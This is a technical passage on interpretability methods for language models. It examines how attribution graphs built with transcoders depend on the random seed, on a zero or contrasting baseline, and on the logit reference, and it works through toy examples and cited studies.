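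Transcoders show a similar dependence on size. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, counted the features that had a strong match in a transcoder trained with another seed. They also counted "neuron features", whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of a single neuron in the model's MLP. The percentages in the second and fourth columns are calculated from their counts.

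| Features in the transcoder | Features that recur | Share of all activations from recurring features | Recurring features that match a neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 (30%) | 29.6% | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 (20%) | 24.9% | 74% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 (13%) | 21.6% | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 (8%) | 20.4% | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 (2%) | 13.7% | 48% |

About nine in ten neuron features recur at every size. Shabalin and Piotrowski write that only neuron features recur, but by their own counts, about half of the recurring features in the largest transcoder match no neuron.

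These results suggest that a second seed would reproduce the late part of a graph better than the early part. For all but one of the transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski tested, neuron features made up at least 40% of the nodes in attribution graphs in the last third of the layers. In early layers the share never exceeded about a third, and it fell further when they pruned the graphs more heavily.

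We can also be less sure that the paths through other features describe the model. A path that crosses an MLP layer uses the transcoder's derivatives instead of the MLP's. When Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the two sets of derivatives, most of the agreement came from neuron features. The remaining features may help reconstruct the MLP's output on a given input but respond differently from the MLP when that input changes.

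Leask and colleagues examined whether any dictionary contains canonical units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that do not break down further. They first added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one trained on the same activations. Some of these features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been incomplete. They then trained another autoencoder, with 2,304 features, on the 49,152 decoder vectors of a GPT-2 dictionary. It explained 55% of the variance in those vectors, using about four features for each.

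Many features in the larger dictionary are therefore partly combinations of broader ones, and a graph could show one node or several for the same contribution. Shi and colleagues note that this test concerns only the decoder vectors. It does not show whether the model itself computes with the combinations or with their parts.

### Whether the axiom should apply

Sundararajan and colleagues justify implementation invariance by defining attribution as assigning credit for the output to the inputs, which doesn't refer to how the network computes the output. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add that without the axiom, credits may carry information about the network's architecture.

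An attribution graph is meant to describe a network's mechanism, so it has to differ between networks that compute the same function by different mechanisms. The networks x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) both compute max(x₁, x₂). At the input (3, 1), switching off the hidden unit in the first network lowers the output from 3 to 1. In the second, the unit is already off, so the same intervention changes nothing. A method that drew the same graph for both networks would be wrong about one of these interventions.

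This does not conflict with the original axiom, because Sundararajan and colleagues limited their claim to the credit assigned to inputs. They write in their conclusion that they have not addressed interactions between inputs or "the logic employed by the network". An attribution graph is an attempt to describe that logic, which the axiom was never meant to cover.

This reply justifies a graph's dependence on the language model, but not on the transcoder. Sundararajan and colleagues object to credits that depend on where training happened to converge. Their objection also applies to a transcoder's random seed, because changing the seed does not change the language model. If the graph is supposed to explain the model, what it shows should not depend on the seed.

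One defence is that different dictionaries describe the model at different levels of detail. Paulo and Belrose recommend viewing a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition", and Leask and colleagues suggest choosing its size to suit the task. This defence works when one graph is a coarser version of another, as when one node for "say 'during'" stands for several specific ones, but not when the graphs contradict each other. For example, the graphs differ on whether Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other in the original model, so they can't both be correct.

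Interventions on the original model can help settle such a disagreement, but they are least informative about long chains. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed features in both the local replacement model and the original, and compared the effects. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers and were no smaller with larger transcoders.

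### Weaker invariances for a mechanism

A graph that describes a mechanism can reasonably differ between two models that compute the same function, but it should not change because of something unrelated to the model. Edges already stay the same when their source feature is rescaled, and path scores stay the same when any feature along the way is rescaled.

When a feature is split, the requirement has to apply to groups of features. If a reader treats the two copies of A as one node, that node has an edge of 2 and an influence of 0.51, the same as A had before the split. Ameisen and colleagues do this with groups called supernodes. They form the groups by hand, because none of the automatic methods they tried, such as clustering the decoder vectors, produced all the groups they needed, so the result depends on who forms them. Grouping also has to come before pruning, which may otherwise remove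 some members of a group.

Grouping can also help when the seed changes. Suppose a group of features together writes the vector (3, 1), and a later feature reads it with the encoder vector (2, −1).

| Dictionary | Directions of the two features | Activations | Edges | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First seed | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 3 and 1 | 6 and −1 | 5 |
| Second seed | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 2 and 1 | 2 and 3 | 5 |

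The individual edges differ in size and sign, but their total depends only on the vector that the group writes. The influence score uses absolute values, so it also depends on the individual edges. With an error edge of 1 into the same target, the group's share of the input would be 7/8 with the first dictionary and 5/6 with the second.

There is some evidence that such groups exist. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature is to have a similar feature in an independently trained autoencoder. Stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text, but they reflected low-dimensional structure that recurred across seeds. In the example above, both dictionaries recover the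 same plane but use different directions within it. Edges between whole groups might still not recur, because the later feature's encoder vector can also change with the seed.

Li directly tested how well graphs transfer between seeds, using TopK autoencoders on two adjacent layers of Pythia-70M. The weight between two features depends on the seed only through their encoder and decoder vectors, because the Jacobian between them is a property of the model. If each feature from one seed is approximately a combination of a few features from another, the same combinations can be used to approximately convert all the weights from one seed's graph to the other's.

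The translated graph nevertheless lost much of its content when each seed kept only the features that its own autoencoder had selected. The lost content was on features that fell just below the selection cutoff and so counted as inactive. The set of selected features changes easily even within a single dictionary. On five public pairs of autoencoders, setting one feature to zero changed which features the next layer selected in 74 to 89% of cases. Two seeds can therefore agree on most of the weights between features and still produce graphs with different nodes.

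Arora and colleagues use the model's own neurons as nodes, so their graphs do not depend on a transcoder's seed. Two different models that compute the same function would still have different graphs, as an account of mechanisms requires. But neurons describe some specific concepts poorly. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases, using 1,500 phrases from web text. For each phrase, they took the transcoder feature and the neuron that best predicted its presence, then checked the text that activated each one most strongly. The transcoder feature responded to the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, and the neuron in almost none.

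## The zero baseline inside activation times gradient

An attribution graph depends on a reference point as well as on a transcoder, although the edge formula never mentions one. For a linear function, completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) allow only one credit for a source: w(a − a′), where a′ is the source's value at the baseline. An edge is a · w. The two are equal only if w · a′ = 0, so for any source that affects the target, a′ must be 0:

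a · w = (a − 0) · w

A's edge of 2 into T is therefore the difference between T's pre-activation with A at 4 and with A at 0.

The value of an embedding or error node is a vector v, and its edge to a target is g · v, where g is the target's gradient at the point where the node writes. Any baseline vector orthogonal to g would give the same edge. But a graph has many targets, and if their gradients span the space, only the zero vector gives the right edge for all of them.

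Sarpong and Commey write that every additive attribution method needs a reference point, stated or implied, and that many gradient implementations use the all-zeros vector. They want studies to report the choice, because it determines what the credits mean.

### The state with every source at zero

When all four of its sources are zero, T's pre-activation equals its constant, −1. In the corresponding state of the whole graph, every embedding and error term is zero and the features take whatever values follow. If neither the model nor the transcoder adds constants, nothing enters the residual stream, so every feature stays off, every logit is 0, and all tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend this kind of baseline, with a neutral prediction and a score close to zero, because the credits then divide up the output itself.

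If the model has constants, such as decoder biases or biases in the attention layers, they enter the stream even without any input and can switch features on. For example, a feature with a threshold of 0 and a constant of 0.2 is active at 0.2 without any input. Edges from that feature still measure its effect relative to 0 rather than 0.2.

No prompt can produce the all-zero state, because every prompt contains at least one token and no token that a model has learned to use has an embedding of zero. The state also keeps the attention patterns and normalization denominators of the real prompt, whereas the original model would compute new ones from zero vectors. Suppose the constants in the stream add up to a vector of length 1, and the recorded denominator is 5. The frozen model divides this vector by 5, but the original model would divide it by about 1, so the constants would have five times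 as much effect in the original model.

The baseline for a single edge sets only that edge's source to zero, but changing the prompt rarely switches off just one feature. Replacing "Dallas" with "Seattle" in the question about state capitals would probably switch off the Texas features, but it would also change an embedding and switch off the Dallas features. A researcher can switch off only the Texas features by intervening on the activations.

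### What zero means for each type of node

A *sparse feature* is usually zero. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small. On average, 79 features were active per token, or about one in 7,500. The proportion was about one in 114,000 for the largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained on their 18-layer model, and one in 128,000 for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

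Individual features differ widely around these averages. Goodfire built a graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should continue with a number above 11. One feature contributes only when the first year ends in 06 to 14, so it is at zero for most other years. The feature with the strongest edge to the answer "18" shows no clear dependence on the year. It can promote 62 even after 1790, where 62 would be wrong. Its edge is measured from zero, so it includes whatever the feature would also contribute after other years.

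A feature that is active on most tokens is rarely zero. Suppose A were close to 4 on 95% of tokens. Its edge of 2 into T would still be correct, but a similar edge would appear in most graphs that contain T, so it would explain little about this prompt.

The zero vector is not the *embedding* of any token. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest it as a baseline for text models, to represent the absence of a word, but it may not be neutral relative to the embeddings. Suppose "Dallas" has the embedding (5, 1), "Seattle" has (5, −1), and the target's gradient is (1, 2). Their edges to the target are then 7 and 3. The first coordinate contributes 5 to both, so most of the edge from "Dallas" does not depend on which of the two cities the prompt names.

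For an *error node*, zero means that the transcoder reconstructs the MLP output perfectly. In the earlier example, the true MLP output was 2.0 and the transcoder gave 1.7, so setting the error to zero replaces 2.0 with 1.7. If a better transcoder gave 1.9, the error would shrink from 0.3 to 0.1 and its edge weights would shrink to a third of their size, even though the model had not changed.

### Moving the zero point

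Zero is a convention, because relabelling a feature's activation leaves the function unchanged. Let a* = a_A + 1, so that A has the value 5 on the prompt and 1 when it is off. T's pre-activation becomes

h = 0.5(a* − 1) + 2a_B − 3a_C + e − 1 = 0.5a* + 2a_B − 3a_C + e − 1.5

On the prompt, h is still 3.5 and the weight of A is still 0.5, but A's edge is now 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 instead of 2, and the constant has fallen by 0.5. The edges add up to 5, which is the difference between 3.5 and −1.5, so completeness still holds. Adding any number k to A's original activation of 4 gives an edge of 0.5(4 + k), so the edge disappears when k = −4.

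Affine scale invariance, the axiom that covers changes of units such as Fahrenheit to Celsius, requires the baseline to be converted to the new units too. If A's baseline is converted to a* = 1, A's credit is again (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 2. The edge changes only because the formula a · w keeps the baseline at 0 in the new units.

Relabelling A does not affect the path scores of the embeddings and error nodes. The path from E₁ through A and T to the logit still scores 4, because A's extra unit comes from a new constant in A. Credit traced back to the starting nodes therefore depends only on those nodes' zero points. Relabelling does raise E₁'s influence score from 0.51 to 0.58, because A now supplies half of T's input instead of 4/9 and A's direct edge to the logit rises from 1 to 1.25. The choice of zero can therefore affect which nodes remain after pruning.

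### Constant shifts in image classifiers

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, made the same change to the inputs of an image classifier. If every image x becomes x + m, a first-layer neuron with pre-activation w·x + b keeps its value as long as its bias becomes b − w·m. For T, with a shift of 1 and a weight of 0.5, the constant falls from −1 to −1.5.

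They compared two networks for handwritten digits, one for pixels between 0 and 1 and the other for pixels between −1 and 0. The networks had the same weights, and their outputs and gradients were the same for corresponding images. Both were 98.3% accurate. Plain gradients gave identical heat maps for the two networks, but gradient times input, integrated gradients (IG) from a zero baseline and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gave different ones.

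The pixel values explain the difference. The digits are white on a black background. In the first encoding, black is 0, so gradient times input assigns no attribution to the background. In the second, white is 0, so the background can receive attribution but the fully white parts of the digit cannot.

IG with a black image as its baseline gave the same heat map for both networks, because the value of black moved from 0 to −1 along with the images. Kindermans and colleagues then replaced the uniform shift with a checkered pattern added to every image, and the pattern appeared in the heat map because the black baseline did not contain it. They also calculated a shift that made the explanation of a digit look like a hand-drawn cat. Of the attribution methods they tested, only PatternAttribution, which sets its reference point from the covariance of the data, was unaffected by all of these shifts.

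They use the term "input invariance" for the property that the other methods lack. Credits measured from zero should match across the two networks, even though the networks receive different numbers, because a reader of the heat map wants to know which parts of the digit mattered, and the digit is the same in both encodings. IG would have passed every test if its baseline had received the same shift as the images, so its failures come from how the baseline was set, not from the integration.

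Kindermans and colleagues add that people would notice a cat in a heat map but might miss a similar distortion in the explanation of an audio or language model. A distortion in an attribution graph could also go unnoticed, since an edge weight of 2.5 looks as plausible as one of 2.

### Decoder biases and the meaning of "off"

Training prevents the shift from a to a + 1 in a real transcoder. The sparsity penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use increases with a feature's activation, so a feature that rested at 1 would incur a penalty on every token. Training therefore determines a feature's zero point, but not its scale. But the MLP output when the feature is off also depends on the decoder bias.

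Suppose an MLP adds the same vector to the residual stream on every token, and this vector raises T's pre-activation by 0.8. A transcoder can store this vector in its decoder bias. The transcoder then outputs the vector even when all its features are off, and the 0.8 becomes part of T's constant term, which has no edge in the graph.

The equations for the cross-layer transcoder contain no decoder bias, so its output is zero when all features are off. The vector then has to come from a feature that is always active or from the error node, and the 0.8 appears in the graph as an edge. The two graphs describe the same model on the same prompt, and each satisfies completeness relative to its own all-zero state, but they differ in how much of the MLP's output has to be explained.

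### Arguments for and against zero

A zero baseline keeps inactive features out of the graph because their activations equal the baseline, which makes their edges zero. If the baseline for C were 1, its edge into T would be (0 − 1) × (−3) = 3, the largest in the toy case, and C would need a node. In a transcoder with 30 million features, a nonzero baseline for every feature could add millions of nodes at each token position.

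Zero also requires no second prompt, so the person building the graph cannot influence the result by choosing one. The zero baseline gives each edge from a feature a meaning that an experiment can reproduce by switching the feature off while holding the target's other inputs fixed.

Leaving out inactive features can also hide the reason for an output. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes only active features matter. The suppressed "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku get no credit because they are inactive both on the prompt and in the baseline. Finding them required comparing the prompt with others about unknown people, which amounts to using a different baseline.

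Another objection to the zero baseline is that someone who asks why the model answered "Austin" usually has an alternative in mind, such as the answer for a different city. A zero baseline removes "Dallas" without replacing it with another city, so an edge from the "Dallas" embedding mixes what is specific to Dallas with what any city name would contribute, as in the example with edges of 7 and 3. This objection is weaker for a feature that only Dallas activates, because that feature would also be at zero for the other city.

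A zero baseline is thus well justified for features that are rarely active, and much less so for embeddings, error nodes and features that are nearly always active. The graph uses zero for all of them, and an edge's size does not show how well justified its baseline is.

### Clamping features to negative values

Ameisen and colleagues report that setting a feature to zero was often too weak an intervention to change the model's output meaningfully, although it should remove the feature's effect if zero means the feature is absent. They therefore clamped features to negative multiples of their original values. In the acronym example, they multiplied the features in each group by −1. For the group "say _A", this had only a minor effect on the logit, and the effect became clear only at −5. When they switched on inactive features, they often needed values well above the features' typical activations.

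They suspect that such experiments capture a mechanism incompletely, even when the features play the roles the graph suggests. One difficulty is that the intervention changes a cross-layer feature's output only up to a chosen layer, because fixing every MLP output would leave the rest of the model unable to respond. Suppose layers in this range supply 1.2 of A's edge of 2, and later layers still supply the other 0.8 during the intervention. Setting A to zero then lowers h by only 1.2. To lower h by the full 2, a researcher would have to multiply A by −2/3.

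Another difficulty is that several features can share a role. The group "say D_" contains six features, while "say _A" contains only one, which also acts on the logit indirectly. In the toy case with a threshold of 0 for T, removing A lowers T from 3.5 to 1.5, but T stays active because B and the error node still support it. Multiplying A by −1 instead lowers h by 4, to −0.5, and switches T off.

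In both examples, zero is still the right value for A when A is off. A JumpReLU activation is never negative, so a negative clamp creates a state that no prompt produces. The need for such a clamp does not show that the feature's resting value is below zero. A negative clamp can also do more than remove a concept. In an example on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers negatively steered a feature for the hex code of green, and the model's answer to "What is the hex value of green?" changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

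The steering results do count against a broader reading of the baseline, that a concept is absent from the model when its feature is at zero. Other features, error terms and later layers can still carry the concept when one feature is off. A's edge correctly gives A's own contribution to T, but it can understate how much T depends on the concept A represents.

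## How other reference points change which features get credit

If a source feeds an affine target with weight w, and its value is a on the prompt and a′ in a reference state, its credit is (a − a′) · w. An ordinary edge is the case a′ = 0. For an embedding or error node, whose value is a vector, the credit is the dot product of the target's gradient with the change in that vector. The weights don't depend on the reference, so the choice of reference affects credit only by changing the difference between a source's value on the prompt and its reference value.

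### Three references for one target

The toy feature T has the pre-activation h = 0.5a_A + 2a_B − 3a_C + e − 1, which is 3.5 on the prompt. The first reference sets every source to zero. The second is an average state, with A at 3 and everything else at 0. The third comes from a contrasting prompt, where A is 4, B is 0, C is 1 and the error term e is 0.5.

| | Value on the prompt | Credit from zero | Credit from the average state | Credit from the contrasting prompt |
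|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Feature B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Feature C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Error node | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sum of credits | | 4.5 | 3 | 5 |
| h in the reference state | | −1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 3.5 minus that value | | 4.5 | 3 | 5 |

Every column satisfies completeness, so completeness is no reason to prefer one over another. Yet A is tied for the largest credit in the first column and has zero credit in the last, where C has the largest credit even though it is inactive on the prompt.

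Moving a reference from 0 to a′ changes a source's credit by −a′w. Because a feature's activation is never negative, this move can only lower the credit of a source with a positive weight, so the ordinary edge is the largest credit that any attainable reference could give that source. If the weight is negative, the credit can only rise.

A loses credit under the average state because it is on for most tokens. Suppose A is at 4 on three quarters of all tokens and at 0 on the rest, which gives the average of 3. No token produces that value, but the credit of 0.5 is the average of the credits A gets when each token serves as the reference. A gets 0 compared with a token where it is on and 2 compared with one where it is off, and three quarters of 0 plus one quarter of 2 is 0.5. If the target is affine and the weights stay fixed, averaging the credits over many reference prompts gives the same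 result as using one average reference.

A real average would also put B and C slightly above zero. If C is at 1 on one token in a hundred and at 0 on the rest, its average is 0.01 and its credit when inactive is (0 − 0.01) × (−3) = 0.03. This credit is negligible for one feature, but a transcoder has millions of inactive features at each token, and their credits could add up to a substantial amount. A graph with an average baseline would need at least one extra node for their total.

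With the contrasting prompt as the baseline, A and the error node get no credit because neither differs between the two prompts. C gets credit because it is absent and would have lowered h by 3 if present.

Sensitivity (a) concerns states that differ in a single variable, so it needs a different comparison, with a second prompt that matches the first except that C is at 1. There T's pre-activation is 0.5, which is 3 lower. Only C changed, so the axiom requires it to get credit, but its ordinary edge is 0. The ordinary edges also fail completeness here, since they add up to 4.5 rather than 3. With the second prompt as the reference point (a′ = 1 for C), C gets 3 and the unchanged sources get 0. The ordinary edges are correct relative to the all-zero state and are wrong only when used to explain why two prompts differ.

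### Features that stay off because others suppress them

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known entities suppress "can't answer" features. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing pairs of prompts about known and unknown people, such as Michael Jordan and the invented "Michael Batkin". They then focused on features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair.

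An example with invented numbers shows how the credit changes. A "can't answer" feature N receives 3 from features for the question, which are the same for Jordan and Batkin. A "known entity" feature K, which is at 1 for Jordan and 0 for Batkin, has a weight of −5 into N. N has a weight of −2 into the logit of a substantive answer.

| | Michael Jordan | Michael Batkin |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation of N | 3 − 5 = −2 | 3 |
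| Output of N | 0 | 3 |
| N's contribution to the answer's logit | 0 | −6 |

An ordinary graph for the Jordan prompt has no node for N, because N is inactive there. With the Batkin prompt as the baseline, N's attribution is (0 − 3) × (−2) = 6, so its inactivity raises the answer's logit by 6.

A new baseline alone does not trace this credit back to K. On the Jordan prompt, the path from K through N scores 0 because N is off, even though K turned N off. DeepLIFT fixes this by using a ratio of changes. Between the two prompts, N's pre-activation falls by 5 and its output by 3, so the ratio is 3/5. K's credit is then 1 × (−5) × 3/5 × (−2) = 6, the correct value. A graph that compares two prompts therefore needs a different rule at each threshold that a feature crosses, as well as different source values.

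Such a graph has at most roughly twice as many feature nodes as an ordinary one, because only features that are active on at least one of the two prompts can differ between them. Thinking of the right second prompt is the hard part. Ameisen and colleagues note that researchers can add an inactive feature to a graph if they already suspect it matters, but that this gives up some of the method's main benefit, which is exploring a model without a hypothesis.

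One proposed search requires no second prompt. It ablates active features one at a time and looks for inactive features that switch on, since these were "one ablation away" from being active. If T has a threshold of 3 and C is at 1, T is off with h = 0.5, and removing C returns h to 3.5, which switches T on. The search would miss T if a second feature also lowered h by 3, because removing either suppressor alone would leave h at 0.5 or below. The search is also slow. At 235 active features per token, the average for Claude 3.5 Haiku, testing each one on a 20-token prompt would take 4,700 runs.

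Averaging over many prompts does not avoid the problem. Ameisen and colleagues also study "virtual weights", the part of a connection that runs through the residual stream alone and is the same on every prompt. Many large virtual weights join features that never occur together and so have no effect. To filter these out, they multiply the virtual weight V between a source s and a target t by a statistic of how the two activations coincide:

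E[a_t · a_s] / E[a_t] · V

This is the average of the source's zero-baseline credit, weighted by how active the target is. If C always keeps T off whenever C is active, the two are never active together, so the expression is zero even though C strongly affects T. The paper acknowledges that the measure handles inhibition badly.

Measuring C from its average instead of from zero would restore its credit. If C averages 0.1, its credit is (0 − 0.1) × (−3) = 0.3. But the same change would bring back the accidental connections, because a feature that, for unrelated reasons, never occurs near T is also below its average whenever T is active. Distinguishing suppression from coincidence requires an intervention or a pair of prompts that differ in the suppressor's activation.

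### Two prompts have two sets of weights

The credits from the contrasting prompt add up to 5, which matches the true difference in T's pre-activation only if T's weights are the same on both prompts. But the part of a weight that runs through attention heads can change from prompt to prompt. Suppose that part makes up 0.2 of A's weight of 0.5, and the heads attend half as strongly on the contrasting prompt. A's weight there is then 0.4, and T's true pre-activation is 1.6 + 0 − 3 + 0.5 − 1 = −1.9 instead of −1.5. The true difference is 5.4, so the credits fall short by 0.4.

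The missing part is the effect of the changed weight on a source that did not change:

a·w − a′·w′ = (a − a′)·w + a′·(w − w′)

For A, the first term is 0 and the second is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. With a zero baseline, the second term is 0 regardless of the weights. Using a contrasting prompt as the baseline loses this advantage.

When a source's activation and its weight both change, the split of credit between them is ambiguous, as with the heating bill. B's activation rises from 0 to 1. If its weight also rises from 1.5 to 2, the formula above gives the activation credit for all 2 units. Changing the activation first and the weight second gives the activation 1.5 units and the weight 0.5. A researcher has to choose an order or average the results of both orders, and then explain the weight's share by other means, such as credit for pairs of features in the attention scores.

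The two prompts must also line up token by token, or a feature can't be compared at the same position in both. In their circuits of autoencoder features, Marks and colleagues keep token positions separate only for sentences built from a template, where each position plays the same role in every sentence. For other text, they first sum each feature's effects over all positions, which makes examples comparable but discards where the effects arose. An invented surname that the model splits into more tokens than "Jordan" would also misalign the prompts.

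### The reference on the output side

A logit also needs a reference point. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a feature that raises every logit by 1 does not change the prediction. Attribution graphs subtract the mean unembedding vector, which removes this uniform shift and makes the mean logit the reference.

The average token is a weak alternative to the model's answer. Ameisen and colleagues built a graph for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which their 18-layer model completes with "basketball" at 65% confidence. One path runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote basketball, football and other sports alike. Another runs from features for Michael Jordan to features about basketball. These basketball features have positive edges into the "basketball" logit and negative edges into the "football" logit.

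The table uses invented sizes for these effects and a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens. A "say a sport" feature raises "basketball" and "football" by 3 each. A basketball feature raises "basketball" by 2 and lowers "football" by 1. A third feature raises every token by 1.

| Quantity to explain | "Say a sport" | Basketball feature | Feature that raises everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "basketball" alone | 3 | 2 | 1 |
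| The same minus the average logit | 2.99 | 2.00 | 0 |
| The same minus the logit of "football" | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Sum of the two sports' logits | 6 | 1 | 2 |

Subtracting the average removes the third feature's credit and changes little else, because the two sports make up a tiny part of the vocabulary. "Say a sport" still gets the most credit. When the reference point is "football", "say a sport" gets no credit, and the basketball feature gets credit for both of its effects. The second row shows why the model names basketball instead of an arbitrary word, and the third row shows why it names basketball instead of football. A reader who asks about the sport will usually want the third row, which circuit-tracer can compute.

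The last row matches the choice of Arora and colleagues, who traced their state-capitals circuits from the sum of the five highest logits. This sum gives more credit to features that promote all the leading candidates, and a feature that raises every logit in the vocabulary is credited five times, once for each logit in the sum.

The logarithm of a token's probability introduces another reference, because its derivative compares the token's logit with a probability-weighted average over the vocabulary. Suppose "basketball" has a probability of 65%, "football" has 20%, and the remaining 15% goes to words that neither feature affects. Then "say a sport" gets 3 − 0.85 × 3 = 0.45 and the basketball feature gets 2 − (0.65 × 2 − 0.20) = 0.9, which reverses the order of the two features. But the log-probability is not linear in the logits, so these credits describe only small changes and need not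 add up to a total. The difference between two log-probabilities avoids this problem because the shared normalizing term cancels, leaving the difference between the two logits.

A graph needs several logit nodes when the model spreads its probability over several tokens. Hanna and Ameisen include the smallest set of tokens that covers 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. Each token gets its own node with the same reference, so subtracting the edges into one node from the edges into another gives the contributions to the difference between the two tokens' logits.

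The references for input and output are independent, and a researcher can set both. The credit of a feature for preferring token t to token k, relative to a second prompt, is

(a − a′) · (w_t − w_k)

if the feature's weights are the same on both prompts. A "say a sport" feature that is equally active for two athletes drops out on either ground.

### References in studies of circuits

Studies that build circuits from gradients use several of these references, sometimes within one paper. For paired prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", Marks and colleagues use activation patching to explain the difference between the log-probabilities of two verb forms. Their simplest estimate of a node's effect, attribution patching, is the contrasting-prompt credit with the opposite sign. A feature for plural nouns can therefore enter the circuit even though it is inactive on "The teacher", while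 a feature that responds equally to both prompts scores zero.

For their work on classifiers and on behaviours that an algorithm had found automatically, they had only single inputs, so their reference was zero. To test a circuit, they used a third reference, setting every node outside it to its average over the dataset. Their score for a circuit C is

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

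where m is the quantity of interest, M the whole model and ∅ the model with every node at its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the model's performance. The score itself has a baseline, then, in both the values outside the circuit and the zero point of the scale.

For an affine target like T, this score equals the circuit's share of the credit, as long as the test and the credits use the same reference. Keeping A and B and setting everything else to zero gives h = 3. The empty circuit gives −1 and the full set of sources gives 3.5, so the score is 4/4.5, or about 0.89. A and B also have 4 of the 4.5 units of credit. The next table compares this circuit with one made of B and C.

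| Values outside the circuit | Faithfulness of A and B | Faithfulness of B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Average state | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contrasting prompt | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Picking the two strongest sources by their ordinary edges gives A and B. This circuit passes a test that sets the omitted source to zero, but fails one that uses its value from the contrasting prompt, because restoring C to 1 lowers h by 3. Picking them by the contrast gives B and C. That circuit scores perfectly against the contrasting prompt but fails with zeros, because it leaves out A's steady contribution. So a circuit tends to pass a test that uses the same reference as the method that selected it.

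Tests of real circuits appear to have the same weakness. Ameisen and colleagues cite Miller and colleagues (2024), who found that existing faithfulness measures are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in how researchers ablate components.

Arora and colleagues ran their subject-verb experiments with both paired and unpaired references. Each neuron's paired reference was its activation on a sentence whose subject had the other grammatical number, and its unpaired reference was zero. They included the unpaired version because real text does not come in matched pairs, and for many behaviours nobody has a hypothesis to build pairs from. They also tested circuits with zeros as well as averages. Zeros are simpler but may put the model in a state it never reaches on real text.

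With both references, the MLP-neuron circuits were small and relevance patching outperformed integrated gradients (IG), so the ranking of methods did not change with the baseline. They did not examine whether the same neurons were selected with both references. The selected neurons could differ largely even if the ranking of methods stayed the same.

Marks and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, and Arora and colleagues used neurons and sparse autoencoders, so neither study shows how much a transcoder graph would change. Transcoder features are rarely active, so an average reference would leave most edges nearly the same. A contrasting prompt, however, could rearrange a graph completely, because it can switch off any feature it doesn't share with the original prompt and switch on others.

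The choice of baseline can change the sign of the credit given to a model's inputs. According to Sarpong and Commey, Sturmfels and colleagues showed in 2020 that IG from a zero baseline and from a mean baseline can disagree on the sign of the credit for most features of the same input. The affine formula suggests that this can happen when a variable's value lies between zero and its mean, because the value is then above one baseline and below the other. If A were at 2 on the prompt, its credit would be 1 from zero and (2 − 3) × 0.5 = −0.5 from the average state. In an image, every pixel darker than average lies between black and the mean, so sign changes should be common. They should be rarer for sparse features, which are usually far above their averages when active.

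### Can the analyst choose the answer?

Someone who wants to play down A can compare the prompt with another on which A is equally active, and someone who wants to stress C can compare it with one on which C is strong. The credits add up correctly in both cases, so completeness does not prevent a biased choice of reference. The faithfulness score does little to prevent it if the same person also picks the reference for that score.

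Sarpong and Commey reply that a baseline is a modelling choice and that different baselines answer different questions. In their view, dependence on the baseline is correct behaviour, and is a fault only when a researcher doesn't state the baseline or presents the result as the canonical explanation. The toy case gives this view limited support. "What raises T above its value with no inputs?" and "Why is T higher here than on the other prompt?" are different questions, and a method that gave A the same credit for both would be wrong about one of them.

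A researcher who states the baseline can still try ten contrasting prompts and publish the most convenient one. Choosing the contrast before building the graph would help, as would using several contrasts. Even when chosen in good faith, the prompts in a single pair can differ in several ways. Replacing "Jordan" with "Batkin" changes whether the model knows the person, but it also changes the spelling, the likely nationality and perhaps the number of tokens, and every feature that responds to one of these differences can receive credit. Requiring a feature to be active in at least one prompt of every pair removes features that respond to a single name.

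There are also limits on how far the reference point can change a feature's credit. Since activations are never negative, A's credit cannot rise above its ordinary edge of 2. If A never exceeds 6 on any text, its credit cannot fall below (4 − 6) × 0.5 = −1. A researcher could report this range beside the edge, and a narrow range would show that the choice of reference point hardly matters for that feature. Embeddings and error terms have no such one-sided limit, because their contributions to a target can be positive or negative in the reference state.

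Once the weights are known, computing each credit from a second reference takes only a subtraction and a multiplication. B is the only one of T's sources that gets the same credit from all three references, because it is zero in each of them. A claim that B drives T therefore does not depend on which of the three a reader chooses.
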